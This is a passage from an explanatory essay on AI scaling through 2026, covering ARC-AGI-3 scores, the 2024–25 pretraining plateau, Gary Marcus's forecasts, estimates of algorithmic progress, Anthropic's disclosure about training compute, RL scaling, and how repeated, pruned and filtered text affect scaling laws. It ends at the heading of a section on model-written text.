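That gap closed within the year. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported a jump from 0.43% to 7.8% between two OpenAI models three months apart. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record the next two steps, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the scores published on December 4.

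| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should succeed in the standard setup. But with its developer's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models that solved the games to keep needing more actions than people, and acknowledges that Astra passed the human baseline.

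Some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Where a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

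The measure also counts only the moves a player makes inside the game. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence takes into account all the experience behind a system's skill, and an action count leaves out the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Astra's result therefore refutes the claim that systems built on language models cannot master unfamiliar tasks quickly, but not his complaint about how much data they consume in training.

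### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, after the Bloomberg report about OpenAI's Orion, the sceptics seemed to be winning the debate. The investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most responsible for its bet on scale, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had flattened.

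The next releases did little to reduce the pessimism. In February 2025 Elon Musk presented Grok 3, with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, as the smartest AI on Earth. When Marcus asked it about recent earthquakes, it described one in Billings, Montana, that never happened. Later that month OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and many users found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster. The AI newsletter Transformer published You's account in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

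GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Those who thought this was only a pause pointed first to a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to use around half its stock for three months. It also needed chips to serve its users, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to run experiments. Most companies also could not fit such a run into a single data centre. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic.

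The other explanation is that reasoning training gave more improvement per dollar than pretraining. Reasoning models had just appeared, and training them further gave comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost of a giant pretraining run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that scaling up pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by summer 2025, so it built what it could in time, a smaller base model with more reasoning training.

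Both explanations are plausible for GPT-5, but they do not account for Grok 4. xAI, Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame xAI's algorithms. That explanation is compatible with the claim that more pretraining still improves models, but it implies that more data helps only when the methods are good.

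Later events suggest that progress in pretraining had paused rather than ended. Developers returned to pretraining in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if it no longer improved models, and OpenAI's loss fell steeply. The company credits research as well as compute, so the recovery does not show that more data caused the improvement.

### How the predictions fared

Marcus publishes dated predictions, which makes his record easy to check. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" quickly failed as a forecast that progress would stop. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that later GPT models fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier ones. Marcus concedes in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he wrote the essay "too soon" but says its key claim was about pure scaling.

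His February 2025 article predicted where progress would come better than how much there would be. He expected that giving models more time to answer would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and the most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics. He also wrote that companies were making "mild improvements" and that nobody had produced a great leap, which no longer held in 2026. He warned of a major financial correction, "possibly soon", and by his own account a stock market correction had arrived by November 2026, 21 months later.

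Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. The AGI forecast is holding by the standard of the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to call Astra AGI, though Musk announced in November that superintelligence was here. It is too early to judge the bubble forecast.

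*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out a more exact bet, on tasks that include converting any published proof into a form a computer can check and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Early in 2026 Marcus reckoned that no system had managed more than four of the tasks, and possibly none had managed any. The proof task now looks within reach. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis and formalised the whole argument, which Marcus says runs to 250,000 pages.

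People who extrapolated from trends did well in the same period. In July Alberto remarked, half in jest, that the trend on ARC-AGI-3 pointed to saturation by the end of the year. Astra saturated the benchmark in September in its developer's setup, though no model has in the standard one. However, Alberto was extrapolating scores over time and had no formula linking them to compute. More cautious forecasters did worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as noting that a week before the proof, they still expected it in 2035.

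The prediction that progress will stall has therefore failed. The events of 2026 do not refute the claim that scaling alone will not suffice, because none of the successes came from scaling alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and then lists what it took: months of guidance from Alpöge; Lean, a program that checks proofs; and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else.

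Alpöge gives Claude more credit. He says he steered them to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, which includes much of the work of improving AI. Marcus and the ARC Prize Foundation set a similar condition. They all expect large gains where a machine can check the answer, but they disagree about how much work is like that.

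Sceptics can still point to weaknesses outside mathematics. In a reply to Musk reported in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that companies have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Other users answered that the teenager had 17 years of experience first, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in messy real work.

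The remaining claim, that scaling alone will not suffice, is hard to test because no leading developer now relies on scale alone, so nobody is running the experiment that could prove it wrong. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus says that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs, to their products while still crediting scale in public. If so, he was right that scale needed to be combined with other methods. But combining methods can also speed up progress, so believing in 2025 that scaling would not suffice was not, by itself, a reason to expect slow progress in 2026.

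## The view that methods matter more than volume

Some researchers expect models to keep improving, but mainly through better training methods, better choice of data and more reinforcement learning rather than through scale. If they are right, neither the amount of text nor the training compute is a good guide to how capable a model will be.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind who went on to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes this case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and she gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Two pairs are weak evidence, since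 the larger models may have been badly trained. But Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the pattern to be systematic.

Her examples are clearest as evidence against adding parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to process more than 22 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter one to use the same compute, so the smaller models that won very probably used less compute too. They may well have processed more text, though, as Chinchilla did when it outperformed Gopher, and in those cases the results support training on more data.

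Ilya Sutskever came to a similar view after years of betting on scale. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because they could put more compute and data into a larger network and know that they would get something better, whereas hiring researchers to look for new ideas offers no such assurance. He thinks this approach is reaching its limits, because pretraining data is finite and compute is already so large that he does not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. In his view, the field is back to research, "just with big computers".

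Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will have the better career. Models resemble the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever also suspects that developers unintentionally choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. That could explain why a model scores well on a hard exam but, when asked to fix a bug, reintroduces one it fixed a minute earlier.

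The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep delivering improvements without stalling, but thinks "something important" will still be missing. He has not said how to test for what is missing, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. His company, Safe Superintelligence, also stands to gain if investors believe that ideas now matter more than size.

### Measuring progress in methods

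Researchers can measure improvements in methods by fixing a score, finding the least training compute anyone needed to reach it, and repeating the measurement a year later. The factor by which the required compute fell is that year's algorithmic progress. It covers everything except the compute, including network designs, optimisers, training schedules, cleaner data and, when the score comes from finished products, post-training.

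Epoch AI bases its estimate on the capability scale behind its index. Ho and colleagues combined leading models' scores with estimates of each model's training compute, then used statistics to split the improvement between extra compute and better software. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 10 index points at any given date, and that a year of better software adds 7.8 points when compute stays the same. The year of better software then had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(7.8/10), or about six.

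At this rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three, a 216-fold reduction. The last figure is about one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Other estimates vary a good deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three that nearly agree: an earlier Epoch AI figure, under which the compute requirement halves every eight months; Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year; and a study of open models that found about threefold. Hans Gundlach, who studies where these gains come from, gets only 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when he holds data and model size fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to match each capability level after some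 developer has first reached it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.)

The table shows what each rate implies. Its last column assumes that compute for leading training runs grows fourfold a year, the figure Ord cites from Epoch AI.

| What the estimate tracks | Yearly gain | Compute requirement halves every | Compute after three years for a result that takes 10^26 now | Share of yearly progress due to methods |
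|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months | 2.4 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Open models | 3× | 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 44% |
| Leading models at the same capability score | 6× | 5 months | 4.6 × 10^23 | 56% |
| Cheapest model to catch up with a given level | 60× | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^20 | 75% |

The lowest figure leaves out improvements in data, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the gains come from them. The essay cites Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling firms with revenues of around $1 billion each, apparently mostly from the big AI labs. The highest figure measures how fast followers catch up. The first developer to reach a level of performance is rarely trying to minimise compute, so the early savings are large. That rate can't reasonably be extended for long, since after three years someone would be matching today's best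 models with several hundred times less compute than GPT-3 took.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A more awkward problem with the usual figures is that most of the gain they credit to algorithms has not been traced to specific methods. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the ideas responsible by removing key innovations of the period from small training runs and measuring how much efficiency fell each time. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Others that they surveyed in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left more than 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

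They traced much of it to innovations that help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Tom Davidson illustrates the idea with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only part of itself for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who compares the two every year as runs grow will record steady algorithmic progress even if nobody has invented anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can be mistaken for a regular flow of new ideas.

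In the 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team could extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Innovations that depend on scale contributed a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms, while those that worked equally well at any size contributed a factor of about 2.6. On this account, better methods drove progress largely because developers kept buying more compute to use them on.

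Davidson accepts the mechanism but doubts that it distorts much inside AI companies. He guesses that they measure progress every few months, against their own recent methods. Compute grows little over such a short time, so the scale effect would inflate their measurements only slightly. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### The 10^26 disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). Under the compute-optimal rule, 10^26 operations would train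 a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Chinchilla processed.

Kaplan published his explanation the same day. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives a full account in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they account for most of the growth in capability, and that pretraining loss is now a much better measure of a model's ability than total training compute. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research.

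Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs is strong but limited evidence against ranking models by the size of their training runs. Anthropic has not published compute for individual models, so outsiders cannot plot capability against it. Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. He estimates that the bigger model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. Anthropic may also be unusual, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

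The figures in the table only partly support "dominates". At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, methods account for a little over half of the industry's yearly gain, and at the older threefold rate, a little under half. But Anthropic's own statement suggests that these rates may be too low. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of closed models. Nesov, for example, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 and now thinks they may have used a quarter of that. If others overestimated the compute of recent Claude models in the same way, they also underestimated how much efficiency had improved.

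Anthropic also has a policy interest in this point. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and since June the company has been urging a threshold of 10^25. That would bring more of its own models under the rules, and McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the figure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) had already questioned whether a model's risks change once its training passes a given amount of compute.

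### Capability without new text

Pretraining needs text that people have written, while RL needs problems and a way to grade the answers. In the usual procedure, as Sutskever describes it in his interview, the developer gives the model a problem, and the model produces thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps of reasoning or action before it offers a solution. A program or another model grades the solution, and the training algorithm uses that grade to adjust the parameters for every step. The model wrote all the text it learns from, and the grades add outside information about which attempts worked.

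RL uses a lot of compute because, on a long task, the model learns nothing until it has finished, and a single grade has to cover every step, good and bad. Sutskever says that each attempt yields relatively little learning and that, based on what he reads on social media, companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining. He expects improvement from value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thinks developers could achieve the same results without value functions, only more slowly.

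Letting a model reason longer at run time makes it more capable without changing its parameters or training data. Each token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it can store an intermediate result, build on it, notice a mistake and start again. This takes more compute, which the user pays for.

The gains are large enough to show in the overall trend. In a December 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because the company adopted large-scale reasoning RL later. Reasoning RL also explains how models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability.

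### What each tenfold increase buys

Ord's estimates from OpenAI's o1 chart, described in the previous section, are the main reason to doubt that this can go on. They imply that a tenfold increase in compute raises the score on a school mathematics contest by about 30 percentage points if the compute is used at answering time, and by about 15 if it is used for RL. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 gained only about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, though it was already near the top of the scale, where points are harder to gain.

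The cost of a tenfold increase in RL depends on how much of the training budget RL already uses. When RL uses 1%, the increase raises the total by only 9%. When it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 50. Early gains from scaling RL therefore added little to training budgets, but if Sutskever's information is right, developers can no longer scale it so cheaply.

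One answer to Ord is that his slopes describe the methods of 2024. Better methods change how much a model learns from each operation, and Anthropic's stated ceiling of 10^26 operations suggests that they have. If Anthropic was already using 10^23 operations on RL in 2025, the ten-thousandfold increase that Ord's slope requires would bring the total to 10^27, ten times that ceiling. Most of the company's 2026 models improved without an increase close to that size.

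Nostalgebraist finds that capability has risen in roughly a straight line since each company's progress accelerated, with no sign that gains from RL are running out. But spending on compute grew exponentially over the same period, which fits Ord's account that multiplying compute by the same factor produces the same gain each time. The straight line is therefore evidence against an early plateau, but not against Ord's account.

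Costs at answering time are also falling, at least in the sense that the industry can run more computation. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. At that rate, the hundredfold increase behind Ord's climb from 20% to 80% would take about three years, unless growth in users absorbs the added capacity first.

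### The compute behind the methods

Defenders of scale reply that finding better methods takes experiments on very large computers. Kaplan concedes this. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research and development, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and RL, even if no single training run is enormous.

Anthropic's spending indicates that it still depends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.9 billion on compute. Only 27% of that served paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. The rest went to training, research and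 free users, which the published figures do not separate.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

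Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, he counts every innovation equally, and Gundlach's results suggest that the most valuable ones may help only in large training runs. A researcher with eight chips could invent such a method and see almost no gain from it. Both findings could be true if small experiments produce many of the ideas and large ones show which are worth using.

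Labs may soon be able to use compute to do the research as well. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI attributes a smaller part of the steep fall in its losses during 2026 to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but it also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

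## How much models gain from more text, repeated text and better text

Researchers can isolate the effect of training text by keeping the model fixed and changing only how much text it trains on, how many times it trains on the same text, or how carefully the text is chosen.

### More text for a model of fixed size

In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, extra text can shrink only the last term if the model size N stays fixed. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give

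1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training on ten times as many tokens reduces the last term to 0.086 and the loss to 1.86. Training on a hundred times as many reduces them to 0.045 and 1.82. Even with unlimited text, a model of this size would have a loss of 1.77.

Those constants came from a faulty fit, and later corrections predict a smaller gain from more text. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit cuts the text term at 1.4 trillion tokens from 0.163 to 0.075. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the constants to 217 of the smaller runs, which cuts the term to 0.038. The table gives the predicted loss of the same 70-billion-parameter model under each set of constants.

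| Constants | 1.4 trillion tokens | 14 trillion | 140 trillion | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

With the Besiroglu constants, training the same model on a hundred times as much text takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss by 0.06. Using that compute to train a 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.09, to 1.89, which is slightly below what the smaller model could reach with unlimited text.

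More text lowers the loss towards a floor, with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in text removes the same share of the remaining excess above that floor, 57% with the Besiroglu constants, so each increase helps less than the one before. The text term's curve is steepest at the start and flattens throughout, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. An S-curve, by contrast, starts slowly and steepens before it levels off. Exam scores may still follow an S-curve as the loss falls, because a score is a different function of the loss.

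The shape of the loss curve is better established than the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as models and data grow. Hoffmann's largest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so the 140-trillion column extrapolates by a factor of 280. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed every model's parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction to test the effect of an accounting error, the fitted irreducible loss ranged from 1.57 to 1.90.

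In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the matching curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would need. Some of the spread arose because the standard procedure stops short of the best possible fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75. A floor quoted to two decimal places, as in the table, therefore comes from just one of many curves that fit the data about equally well.

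### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the same text again, which Hoffmann's runs did not test. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was for some years the standard guide to how well this works. Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on as many as 900 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, models of the same size processed the same total number of tokens, but the amount of distinct text varied. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once.

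From these runs they fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated pool is worth:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant of about 15. A pool of 100 billion tokens is worth about 370 billion new tokens after four passes and about 1.05 trillion after 16. No number of passes makes it worth more than 1.6 trillion.

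Under this formula, further passes can stop helping but can never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they do. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, on up to 6 billion distinct tokens and for up to 16 passes. The extra loss from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats. It was also worse for larger models and smaller pools, presumably because a large model has room to memorise a small pool, and what it memorises does not help it predict unfamiliar text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

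penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant.

The penalty reverses some practical advice. Muennighoff's team had recommended using extra compute for more passes over the text before adding parameters. Lovelace's team recommends adding parameters first once compute is plentiful relative to text. It attributes the disagreement to a choice in the earlier analysis. Lovelace's team tested the advice by training the model that each rule recommends. The table shows the results for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations.

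| Rule followed | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, counting repeats as new text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The penalty also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that pulls parameters towards zero.

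Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth*, explain a good deal of the remaining disagreement. They worked out how many new tokens would have given a model the same improvement as the repeated ones did. Across models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. Value then fell with every further pass. The number of passes at which the average repeated token is worth half a new one is roughly

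2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

with repeats included in the token count. They measured about four to five passes for training budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. So the familiar rule that four passes are nearly free is right for some budgets, too cautious for long training runs and too generous for short ones.

Larger models tolerate less repetition when the supply of text is fixed. When models of different sizes trained on the same pool, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the pool grew in step with the model, the best number barely changed. With a fixed pool, more compute eventually makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between model size and passes. For half a billion distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 164 million parameters and about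 five passes.

Suppose Chinchilla's developers had made their tenfold increase by training on the original 1.4 trillion tokens ten times. That would come to 200 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the rule puts the half-value point at about ten passes. The 12.6 trillion repeated tokens would then be worth about 6 trillion new ones, and the loss would be about 1.94, compared with 1.93 for new text. This estimate is rough, since Chai and Xiong measured the rule on models at least 190 times smaller than Chinchilla.

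The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that reading each slice of text many times in a row, instead of spreading the passes out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same token counts. Other researchers change the training task. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, add a second task in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden, and estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one, gain more from a limited amount of text than ordinary models do.

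### Throwing text away

If repeating text in training helps a model nearly as much as adding new text, much of the new text may contain little new information. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) took the small exponents in scaling laws as a sign that most training examples are redundant, and asked what happens when a developer discards them.

Their theory covers a very simple network that learns to sort examples into two classes. It predicts that a developer with plenty of examples should keep the hard ones, which show exactly where the boundary between the classes lies, while a developer with few should keep the easy ones, because the network has yet to learn the basics. If the developer discards a larger share as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, far faster than under a power law.

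This depends on ranking the examples correctly. In the theory, a rough first network ranks them, and the quality of the ranking is measured by the angle between that network's boundary and the true one. With an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. With 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed the predictions on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could discard 20% of the images without losing accuracy, though most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly.

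Text is harder to rank, because it has no labels and the strangest text is often rubbish. Marion, Wang and colleagues (*When Less is More*, 2023) scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text by how well an existing language model predicted each passage, then trained new models on the most predictable, the least predictable or the middle part. The middle part worked best, and keeping the most predictable text did not work well. A model of 124 million parameters trained on the middle 50% had a perplexity 0.97% lower than one trained on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the best reduction was 1.5%.

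A 1% gain is far from exponential improvement. Marion's models also trained on the same number of tokens whether or not the text was pruned, so pruning saved no training compute. The smaller models processed 33 billion tokens, which is 4.4 passes over the full set or nearly nine over half of it. The experiment therefore shows that half the distinct text, repeated twice as often, worked as well as the full set.

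Later theory suggests that pruning can beat the power law in fewer cases than first hoped. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one cannot do so when they keep 30% or less of the data. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) works out when discarding examples is the best policy and finds the same switch from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the pool grows. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to small, carefully chosen sets of worked solutions, which have produced striking results in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a much easier setting than pretraining because the model has already learned the basics from trillions of tokens.

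### Filtered web text

Filtering the web works better than pruning in Marion's sense, because it removes text that teaches the wrong things as well as text that teaches nothing new. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started with 240 trillion tokens of open web data, kept the training recipe fixed and varied the filters. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

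In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used a language model to grade web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those grades. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of the selected text matched the MMLU score of one trained on about 300 billion tokens of the unselected text.

On MMLU, selecting better text improved scores about as much as training on eight times as much text. But MMLU consists of exam questions, so pages that resemble teaching material are likely to help more with it than with most other tasks.

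In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how text quality affects the scaling law. They made 23 versions of a web collection by removing duplicates, filtering in different ways or having a language model rewrite pages, then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on them. All five constants in the scaling law differed between versions. At the compute used to train Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the best number of parameters differed between versions by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182.

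This seriously qualifies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule has held up in several re-analyses, but they all used Hoffmann's runs and therefore the same text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier finding by DeepSeek's researchers that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. The ranking of the 23 versions also changed with scale, so the filter that works best in a small test may not work best in a large run.

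The figure of 182 may be unreliable, though. Llama 3.1 took nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest run that Ardalani's team could have made within its stated limits, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's work shows how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ over much shorter extrapolations. The fitted irreducible loss for the version without exact duplicates also looks wrong, because a value of 0.05 would make web text almost perfectly predictable. The same fit is the basis for the claim that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times as efficient. It is safer to conclude that the best ratio depends strongly on the text, and that removing duplicates saves more compute than the number of deleted tokens suggests.

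### Text written by models

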